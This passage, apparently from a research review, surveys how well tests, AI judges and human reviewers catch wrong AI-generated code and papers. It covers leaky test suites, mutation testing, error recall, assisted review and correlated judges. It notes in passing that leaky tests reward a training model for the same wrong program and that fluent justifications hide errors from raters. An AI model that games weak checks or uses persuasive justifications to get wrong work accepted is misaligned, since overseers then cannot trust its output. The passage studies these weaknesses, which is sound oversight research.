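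The agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the accepted ones. This percentage isn't *f* either, since its denominator is accepted work. The wrong programs came from 74 of the 106 problems, so at least 70% of the problems were leaky. The raw results had contained 729 suspected errors. The researchers withdrew 125 of these, nearly all on one problem, when a larger group of accepted programs contradicted the expected output. Another 15 were rounding differences.

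An extra set of tests can also mislead in this way when people assume its results are always correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on MBPP problems and examined every program from one set of runs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. Only about 48% of these 2,821 programs were wrong. Some of the rest were correct programs that the larger set rejected. Zhang also notes that leaky tests accept the same wrong program every time, so rerunning them doesn't help, and a model in training is rewarded each time it writes that program.

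*CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after an audit of its tests and problem descriptions. The new tests failed 83 programs that had passed and passed 87 that had failed. This changed 9% of the labels but would hardly change the average score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 66%, whereas OpenAI had estimated that 30% were broken. Both figures include tasks with other defects, such as tests that are too strict, so neither measures the share of tasks whose tests accept wrong code.

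A more direct way to estimate *f* is to run tests on programs known to be faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) did this with two sets of programs labelled as buggy. The released tests accepted 12 of 164 (7%) from HumanEval and 35 of 40 (88%) from QuixBugs, a set of short algorithms.

### Where AI-written tests have gaps

AI systems now write many of the tests as well as the code. Shi and colleagues studied what these tests miss. They had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions under four sets of instructions, producing 14,320 test files. For each function, they listed the inputs and paths that a thorough tester would try, then checked the tests against the list.

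The tests nearly always included both values of a true-or-false input. They included missing values ("null") in 34.8% of the cases where these were possible, empty values in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. The actual figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the inputs.

To check whether the tests covered error handling, the researchers deleted the code that runs when something goes wrong. The tests' average score for detecting the deletion was only 0.10 out of 1. The average was 0.31 for deletions of the fallback branch, which handles any case the program does not list. The tests concentrated on normal use, as human-written tests also tend to.

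An ordinary mutation score can hide such gaps when the tool plants no faults there. PIT, the standard Java tool, planted faults in only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. Shi and colleagues planted faults in 98% of those statements, and the tests' mutation score was 0.475.

The tests also detected crude faults more often than subtle ones. They detected 83% of the variants that returned nothing in place of an object, but only 33% of those that returned an object with the wrong contents.

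Better instructions helped somewhat. With the simplest instructions, GPT-5.4 tried missing values in 33% of cases. Planning the tests first raised this to 66%, and a round of feedback on surviving variants raised it to 69%. Feedback raised the figure for negative numbers more, from 43% to 62%.

An AI that forgets about empty inputs when writing a program will probably forget to test them too. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services to compare tests written by the AI that built them with tests from an independent AI verifier. The builder's programs were correct before the faults were added, but its tests missed subtle interactions. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation caught significantly more faults, though its tests occasionally required the wrong behaviour. Using a model from another company brought no further improvement in this small study.

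### Do planted faults resemble the mistakes AI authors make?

A mutation score estimates the detection rate in real use only if the tests catch planted faults about as often as they catch the author's own mistakes. There is good reason to doubt that they do. Traditional tools plant faults such as changing `>` to `>=`, but boundary mistakes like this were uncommon when Yu and colleagues read 100 of the AI-written patches that only their new tests rejected. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case and overlooked others. Six mishandled a boundary, and one was an off-by-one error.

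The sample exaggerates the mismatch because it contains only mistakes that the original tests missed. Simple slips may be more common among all AI mistakes than in this sample, and the original tests may have caught most of them. But anyone who relies on a passing result needs to know about the mistakes that tests miss.

The traditional defence of planted faults rests on two assumptions, which *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also adopts. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so their faults are small. The *coupling effect* is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones. The 2014 study by Just and colleagues supports the coupling effect for most of its faults. However, those faults came from human programmers, and an incomplete fix can lack a whole branch of the program, which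 is not a small fault.

Another reply is to plant more realistic faults. *Veritas* imitated incomplete fixes by removing one block of changes from the reference patch. The shortened patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE, though it would be an equivalent variant if the missing block was inessential. AI models can also write the faults. Chang and colleagues set one model to write variants that evade the tests and another to write tests that catch them. The resulting tests also found more real faults, improving detection by 8.56% over the best earlier AI method on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs.

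The objection is weaker against the results on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues planted faults only to help write better tests, and the 2,184 patches those tests rejected were real attempts by AI agents. Unrealistic faults could make the new tests miss some kinds of mistake, so the true number may be higher, but they can't make a correct patch wrong. Even an unrealistic fault reveals a gap in the tests if the faulty program passes them, though the code's author may never write that program.

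For an estimate of *f* itself, the planted faults need the right mixture. If tests accept a share *f*<sub>*k*</sub> of mistakes of kind *k*, and that kind makes up a share *w*<sub>*k*</sub> of the author's mistakes, then

*f* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × *f*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Suppose tests accept 5% of simple slips and 50% of incomplete fixes. Planting only slips would give an *f* of 5%, but if 35% of the author's mistakes are incomplete fixes and the rest are slips, the real figure is about 21%. Planted faults can supply *f*<sub>*k*</sub>, the acceptance rate for each kind of mistake. The weights, which are the shares of each kind, have to come from a sample of the author's own mistakes, including those the tests rejected. A new model may need a new sample.

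## How many errors do AI and human reviewers catch?

A research paper has no test suite, so its reviewer has to notice problems such as a table that contradicts the text or a method that can't support the conclusion. Because reviewers usually return a list of problems instead of a verdict, researchers measure them by *error recall*, the share of a paper's errors that they find. Researchers mostly plant the errors themselves so that they know how many there are, as programmers do with bugs in code.

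In 2026 the best AI systems found 99% of the errors on one benchmark and 71% on another. Human journal reviewers in two older trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors.

### Recall of 99% on economics papers

The 99% comes from Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich, which used AI to write 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. Having experts review them all would have cost too much, so *Verifying the Verifiers: Towards Autonomous Policy Evaluation* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI verifiers could review them. This paper is unrelated to Seo and colleagues' study of fact-checkers.

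Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first classified the errors such papers can contain, in what they call the CRED codebook. It deals with claims that are either true or false. Suppose a paper states that it used data from the US Census Bureau, ran a certain kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good verifier should report any of these statements that is false. They don't claim that the codebook covers every error, and they expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the international classification of diseases. Recall on their benchmark therefore covers only the kinds of error in the codebook.

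The main test uses papers with a single known error. The first "reasoning" models, about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The best model's miss rate therefore fell from about 70% to 17% in roughly the first year, then to 1% in the next five months.

Prices fell even faster. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of models, mostly ones with freely downloadable weights, were especially good value.

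A verifier can raise its recall by reporting more problems, so recall should be reported alongside precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott asked an expert to judge whether the findings of one verifier, Codex 5.5 high, were valid. That model had the best recall when they chose it, but a different model reached 99% recall, so the precision results don't describe the model with that score.

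Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this on papers with two errors, using 18 combinations of model and settings, compared with 80 in the main test. The 18 did not include all of the newest models. AI-written papers probably contain several errors in most cases. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist*, which reported that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on the 1,000 papers. The verifier found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842, some of which invalidated the main result.

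Missed errors matter more to someone correcting a paper, who needs the whole list, than to someone deciding whether to reject it, who needs only one reported error. If a paper has five errors and the verifier finds each one independently, a recall of 99% gives a 95% chance of finding all five, while a recall of 71% gives an 18% chance.

To use a list of errors as an accept-or-reject check, the reader must decide which errors justify rejection. In the scan of 1,000 papers, rejecting any paper with an error would have rejected all of them, without distinguishing better papers from worse ones. Rejecting only papers with severe errors would have accepted 158. The true and false acceptance rates therefore depend on the reader's threshold for rejection as well as on the verifier's recall.

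Confidence scores might help draw that line. If a verifier's scores were well calibrated, findings given 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time, and people could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary.

### Why another benchmark gave 71%

The 71% comes from Litvak's test, which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort was the best of the eleven systems and caught 71 errors. Pooling the findings of all eleven raised the total to 93. Chance can't explain the gap between 71% and 99%, since a 95% interval around 71 out of 100 runs from about 61% to 80%.

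Newer models are part of the explanation. Litvak ran GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and the first model to reach 99% on the CRED benchmark did so in July. But the best models had already reached about 83% in February, before any of Litvak's runs, so at least 12 of the 28 points must have some other cause.

One possible explanation is the number of errors per paper. Litvak put ten errors in each paper, while the main CRED test uses one. The two-error test's result fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how far recall would fall with ten.

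The choice of errors has the best evidence behind it. Recall of planted errors depends on how hard the person planting them tried to hide them. Litvak drew up 62 categories of error, from statistical mistakes to overgeneralisation, and used them to write a first set of errors. The models scored so well on this set that the benchmark was useless, so Litvak made the errors subtler over several rounds, often by deleting text instead of changing it. In one paper Litvak removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. The first set would have given a result much closer to the 99%.

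Every system missed the same seven deletions. One of these removed a paper's statement about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, the authors might have tried many analyses and reported the best one, so a careful reviewer would ask about that.

Psychology itself is unlikely to be the reason for the lower score. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, ranging from econometrics to genomics. The errors were altered mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning and flaws in experiments or their analysis. Their best system also used GPT-5.5, and it caught 71.6%, almost the same as Litvak's. Six models together caught 83.3%. (Why pooling helps, and by how much, is a question for the next section.)

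The experiment also shows that the same model can do much better with a different procedure. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when asked to review a whole paper at once, and 71.6% when used with OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. This helped most with errors in prose, such as faulty reasoning, where recall rose from 36.8% to 68.4%. A verifier that works through a codebook of possible errors might improve similarly, especially if the benchmark draws its errors from the same codebook.

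Who wrote the papers may also matter. Litvak and Nguyen's team planted errors in papers by human researchers, whereas Project APE deals with AI-written papers. It's hard to separate the effect of this difference from the effects of all the others.

Litvak counted the errors each system caught but did not measure false alarms, which favours systems that make more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and an AI judge matched them to 71 planted errors. Some of the remaining comments were surely about genuine faults in the original papers, and others were probably wrong. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, caught 52 errors with 227 comments.

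A higher price did not reliably mean higher recall. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine, a commercial reviewing service, cost about $50 and caught 57 errors. But Refine did catch the most errors that no other system found.

Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence about false alarms from a public version of OpenAIReview. Users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and most complaints were about false positives or trivial points. These votes are only a loose guide to precision, because users chose which comments to vote on and an author may dislike a correct criticism.

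### Errors that authors really made

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so some researchers use errors that came to light after publication. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error on the list. The other models scored close to zero, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether they found the error.

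These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models from the same period found only about 30% of the errors on the CRED benchmark, so much of SPOT's low recall is due to weak models and not just to real errors being harder to find. Collections like SPOT also include only errors that the journal's reviewers missed and somebody noticed later, so the errors are probably hard to spot but not the hardest.

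A newer, much smaller test on real errors used four published papers in economic theory. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Refine to check the papers, each of which had an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Some models' training data may also have included discussions of the errors, which would have inflated these results.

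With only four papers, a model that finds none of four errors could still have a true recall as high as 53% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. The result is a reason not to apply the 99% to errors in proofs, but it gives little idea of the right figure.

Other recent studies run an AI checker on published work and count what it reports, but they can't measure recall because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked papers from leading AI conferences and a journal, and its checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a model to rerun the published code and data behind economics articles. Across 4,452 packages of code and data, the model flagged discrepancies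 with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. This figure isn't an error rate, because a discrepancy may be a rounding difference or a serious error.

*The Economist* had Refine review 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models read each paper, and a person checked it for serious errors. They raised 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. Since Refine missed 43 of Litvak's planted errors, it may have missed some grave ones here. As *The Economist* notes, the result isn't directly comparable with the 842 severe cases among the 1,000 AI-written papers.

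### What journal reviewers catch

Medical journals ran planted-error trials on human reviewers long before anyone tried them on AI. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. They were mainly testing whether reviewers would catch more errors if the authors' names were hidden or if reviewers had to sign their reports, and neither change helped. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, a recall of 25%. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none.

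Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger trial in 2008, with 607 BMJ reviewers. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a training course, a self-taught training package or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Training made little difference. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

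These figures are not directly comparable to the 71% for AI, because the errors and the task were different. An editor asks a reviewer whether to publish the paper, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may see no reason to list eight more.

Reviewers who miss most errors can still have a fairly low false acceptance rate. In Godlee's trial, only 16% of reviewers mentioned none of the paper's eight weaknesses, so an editor who rejected the paper whenever a reviewer mentioned one would have accepted it 16% of the time. If every reviewer had found each weakness independently with a probability of 25%, the figure would have been 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or 10%. The real figure is higher because reviewers vary, and the careless ones miss nearly everything. This rule would also reject many good papers, since reviewers nearly always find something to criticise.

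In October 2026, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct". The comparison was about the quality of the reviews, though, and a review can be clear, thorough and useful to an editor but still miss a planted error. King and Worthington also cite a comparison of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

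### People who check with an AI's help

People and AI systems often review work together. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets and covered tasks such as recognising unsafe plans or deceptive answers. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

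In the first kind of assistance, Anthropic's Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the person, who could edit everything.

| | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
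| On questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| On questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. A human check can correct the model only on questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. These made up 12.7% of all questions when people worked without help and about 7% when they had Sonnet's help.

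The results were similar when people judged detailed plans for AI agents. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. For a check that accepts the plans people judge safe, the share of unsafe plans accepted (*f*) rose from 10% to 19% with Sonnet and 15% with Gemini. The share of safe plans accepted (*t*) also rose.

Shi, Christ and colleagues stress that these comparisons are observational and do not identify the causal effect of assistance. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so nobody can tell whether the method or the model made the difference. Still, there are signs that people tended to follow the model. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about values,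 even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred.

Better causal evidence comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned people different kinds of help for checking facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible wrong answers. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and judged the facts about as accurately. People given the explanations also worked faster, but they were less likely to detect errors. The model had been told to justify the answer it was given, so an explanation that weighed both sides might do less harm.

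Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an assisted reviewer. If the assistant is right on a share *a* of the items,

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy where the assistant is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy where it is wrong).

The more accurate the assistant, the less a reviewer's accuracy on its mistakes affects overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, both on items the assistant gets right and on items it gets wrong. With the assistant's help, the same reviewer is right on 99% of the items the assistant gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%, which is no better than the assistant alone, and the reviewer now misses 80% of the assistant's mistakes instead of 10%. Anyone who relies on people to catch an AI's errors therefore needs a separate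 figure for their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong.

Combining the two sets of answers afterwards could avoid this problem, because people would judge without seeing the model's answer. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted humans would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to get close to that result by using each side's confidence to choose between their answers. Across 260 set-ups, some of which included assisted answers, even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for every question.

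### Faults that give no sign

People are much better at catching errors when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. They did not know that the researchers had chosen the agent's output in advance. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. On the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

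Participants easily identified the visible faults but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), which gives an *f* of about 61% for code with silent defects. Even if they had accepted all correct code, their approval would have provided only about 0.7 bits of evidence.

Participants' confidence was not much help in identifying solutions that still contained a silent defect. Of the 43 such solutions, 34 received a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. This doesn't show that spending longer would have led them to the defect, since fixing one also takes time.

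Success also varied with skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the 39% may not carry over to other defects.

The participants also seemed to become more alert after a visible fault, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer's *f* depends on what the reviewer has just seen, and long runs of correct work make it worse.

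### Whether a justification helps

AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and these could help a reviewer to spot mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of which of these happens, called *balanced verifiability*. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

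- correct answers that the rater accepted
- correct answers that the rater rejected
- wrong answers that the rater rejected
- wrong answers that the rater accepted

A rater then judges the same answers with the justification, and the measure is the average of the accuracies in the four groups. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, for an average of 0.5, however often the AI is right. A score of 1 means raters with the justification always reach the right verdict. Like balanced accuracy, the measure gives wrong answers as much weight as correct ones. It also gives answers that were hard to judge without help as much weight as easy ones, so it can differ a lot from a reviewer's accuracy in practice.

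In a small test with competition mathematics problems, 19 students correctly judged 83.6% of answers without a justification and 80.9% of answers with one. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues used AI raters for the rest of their experiments because they considered the raters' agreement with the students good. Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement, and most researchers would call that moderate.

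With these raters, more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability on all five sets of questions. The drop came mainly from wrong answers, which fits the earlier finding that detection rates fall as the author gets stronger. Training on human preferences may contribute. Raters who were given the justification rejected 72% of the wrong answers in the hard group from one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, before this stage of training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes every justification read more fluently, which removes clues that something is wrong.

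Two methods of rewriting the justifications helped. For mathematics, the model compared its answer with several alternative attempts and rewrote the justification to mention any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewritten justification included the results of an external fact-check. Both methods gave the rater information that the original justification did not contain. Changing only the style of the justification did not help, nor did matching its wording to the model's confidence.

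## How strong is a partial check, or several checks together?

A long AI-written report may contain hundreds of claims, and a reviewer with an hour can check only a few. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much the reviewer learns if those few are all true.

### Checking some of the claims

Suppose a document has *n* claims, of which *k* are false. The reviewer picks *b* claims at random, checks each one perfectly, and passes the document if none of them is false. There are C(*n*, *b*) ways to pick *b* claims out of *n*, and C(*n* − *k*, *b*) of them avoid every false claim, so

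P(pass) = C(*n* − *k*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

For a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and an audit of five, it's easier to pick the claims one at a time. The first is true with probability 38/40, the next with probability 37/39, and so on:

38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = 0.763.

The flawed document passes 76% of the time. If it had 400 claims, still with two false ones and an audit of five, it would pass 97.5% of the time.

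This probability is the audit's *f*, its false acceptance rate for documents with *k* false claims. Its *t* is 100%, because a document without false claims always passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1/*f*. If half of all documents are free of errors and the rest have two false claims each, an audit of five claims gives:

| Claims in the document | *f* | Evidence from a pass | Passing documents without errors |
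|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 2.2 bits | 82% |
| 40 | 76% | 0.39 bits | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 0.19 bits | 53% |
| 400 | 97.5% | 0.04 bits | 51% |

At 400 claims, the audit is nearly worthless. An author can cause this just by adding true claims, which make a flawed document more likely to pass and a pass less informative.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula by simulating audits of artificial documents assembled from claims that already had labels. The simulated reviewer used those labels and never made a mistake, so the experiment tests the arithmetic, not how well anyone reviews. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of the false claims they check would pass the flawed 40-claim document 81% of the time instead of 76%.

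To keep the value of a pass constant, the audit has to grow with the document. If a passing document should have an 80% chance of being free of errors, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, 40 out of 80, or 200 out of 400. (An 80% target makes sense if publishing a flawed document does four times as much harm as publishing a good one does good.)

All this assumes that long documents contain no more false claims than short ones. If one claim in twenty is false at any length, a 400-claim document has 20 false claims and passes an audit of five claims 77% of the time, about as often as the 40-claim document. But longer documents are then less likely to be error-free. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, 67% of 40-claim documents have no errors, compared with 2% of 400-claim documents. Bańka and Chudziak keep the base rate at 50% for every length, which favors long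 documents.

Spot checks are much better at estimating the *share* of claims that are false. If none of 300 randomly chosen claims are false, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the claims are false, whether the document has a thousand claims or a million. That is useful for a database, where each wrong entry does a little harm, but much less useful for a proof, which one false step can invalidate.

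### Adding independent checks

Another way to get more evidence is to run a second check on the same work and accept only what passes both. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, given whether the work is correct, they both accept correct work with probability *t*<sub>1</sub> × *t*<sub>2</sub> and wrong work with probability *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub>. Dividing one by the other shows that the likelihood ratios multiply, so the bits add:

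| Work must pass | *t* | *f* | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 3.2 bits |
| Check B | 60% | 1% | 60 | 5.9 bits |
| A and B | 57% | 0.1% | 570 | 9.2 bits |
| Two independent checks like A | 90% | 1% | 90 | 6.5 bits |

Two independent checks like A are better than B because they let through the same share of wrong work but accept 90% of correct work instead of 60%.

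Stacking checks also rejects more correct work, because each check wrongly rejects some. In an example from Aksu, an author is right 55% of the time and each check has a *t* of 80% and an *f* of 20%. After five independent checks, 99.9% of the accepted work is correct, but only a third of the correct work passes all five, so the author has to make more attempts.

Requiring every check to accept also discards some information. If A accepts a piece of work and B rejects it, the evidence is 3.2 − 1.3 = 1.9 bits in its favour. At a base rate of 50%, such work is correct 79% of the time, and someone who can tolerate a few errors might want to keep it.

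### When checks make the same mistakes

The independence condition applies to the checks' mistakes, not to their verdicts in general. Two good checks will agree most of the time because both are usually right, and that does no harm. Agreement is a problem when the checks tend to accept the same wrong work.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If ρ is the correlation between the two checks' mistakes on wrong work, the share of wrong work that both accept is

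joint *f* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(*f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) × *f*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>)).

For two checks with the error rates of check A, and the same correlation on correct work, this gives:

| Correlation | Joint *f* | Joint *t* | Evidence if both accept | Added by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 6.5 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.93 | 4.1 bits | 0.8 bits |
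| 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 3.2 bits | 0 bits |

A correlation of 0.5 removes about three quarters of what the second check would have contributed.

A low correlation can be just as bad when the checks have different error rates. The joint *f* of A and B can't exceed 1%, because B accepts only 1% of wrong work. It reaches 1% when A accepts all the wrong work that B accepts, and the correlation is then only 0.30. Adding A to B would then catch no additional errors and could only lead to some correct work being rejected. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value the two error rates allow.

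Fifteen open-weight models judged whether statements were true. On average, 13.3% of the false statements were accepted by both models in a pair. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers lowered this to 9.1%, but only because those verdicts were more accurate, as the mistakes were no less correlated.

In this experiment, pairing AI judges from different model families hardly helped, although people often combine models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family, but their joint *f* was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but their joint *f* was higher, at 8.9% compared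 with 8.4%. The joint *f* of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models are much more accurate than others. Choosing a more accurate second judge may therefore help more than choosing one that differs more from the first.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, they have both accepted a false statement, because the two statements can't both be true. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the joint *f*. The count misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct verdicts.

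### The shared blind spot

In the worst case, some wrong work gets past every check of a certain kind. Gutiérrez models this by supposing that a share *c* of the wrong work lies in a blind spot common to all the critics, who otherwise err independently. If each check accepts a share *g* of the wrong work outside the blind spot, then *m* checks together accept

joint *f* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*<sup>*m*</sup>.

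Adding more checks shrinks only the last term. Suppose several checks each have an *f* of 10%, half of which comes from a shared blind spot that covers 5% of wrong work. Two of them together accept 5.3% of wrong work and three accept 5.01%, but the rate stays above 5% however many are added. Since *t* is at most 1, unanimous acceptance carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits. Gutiérrez argues that lowering that floor requires adding something of a different kind, such as new evidence, a formal proof or a human expert.

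The correlation between two checks isn't enough to find the floor. If each check has an *f* of 10% and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, any two checks will both accept 5.5% of wrong work. These figures could come from a shared blind spot that covers 5.3% of wrong work, in which case ten checks would still accept 5.3%. They could also arise if some wrong work is more deceptive than the rest, with no sharp boundary. If the chance of acceptance follows a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, ten checks would accept only 1.3%, and more checks would keep lowering that. Telling these cases apart requires counting how much wrong work gets past many checks at once.

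Pooling reviewers means accepting only what none of them objects to, and Litvak's experiment with eleven AI reviewers shows its limit. All eleven missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, we would expect fewer than one error to get past all of them, given how many each reviewer found alone.

Checks can agree even when they share a large blind spot. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that an error common to all judges survives averaging and produces little disagreement. Detecting the error from the judges' scores requires an outside standard or further assumptions.

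### Majority votes among AI judges

Many people let AI judges vote instead of requiring them all to agree. If the judges make mistakes independently, voting lowers both error rates substantially. A majority vote of three checks like A would accept 99.3% of correct work and 2.8% of wrong work.

Real judges gain much less. A common way to express this is the effective number of votes. If *m* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average vote fluctuates as much as that of

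*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the 2.2 votes mentioned earlier and a limit of about 2.6 for any number of similar judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to label product data, arrived at 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and instructions. The correlation there was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

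The nine judges labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these items are ambiguous, since people disagreed about them too. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

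The panel also failed to clearly beat its best judge. It was right 72.0% of the time on one set of items, against 71.8% for the best judge, and 77.7% on another, against 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, apart from one unstable method. However, the SynthAVE panel beat each of its members, so voting can help.

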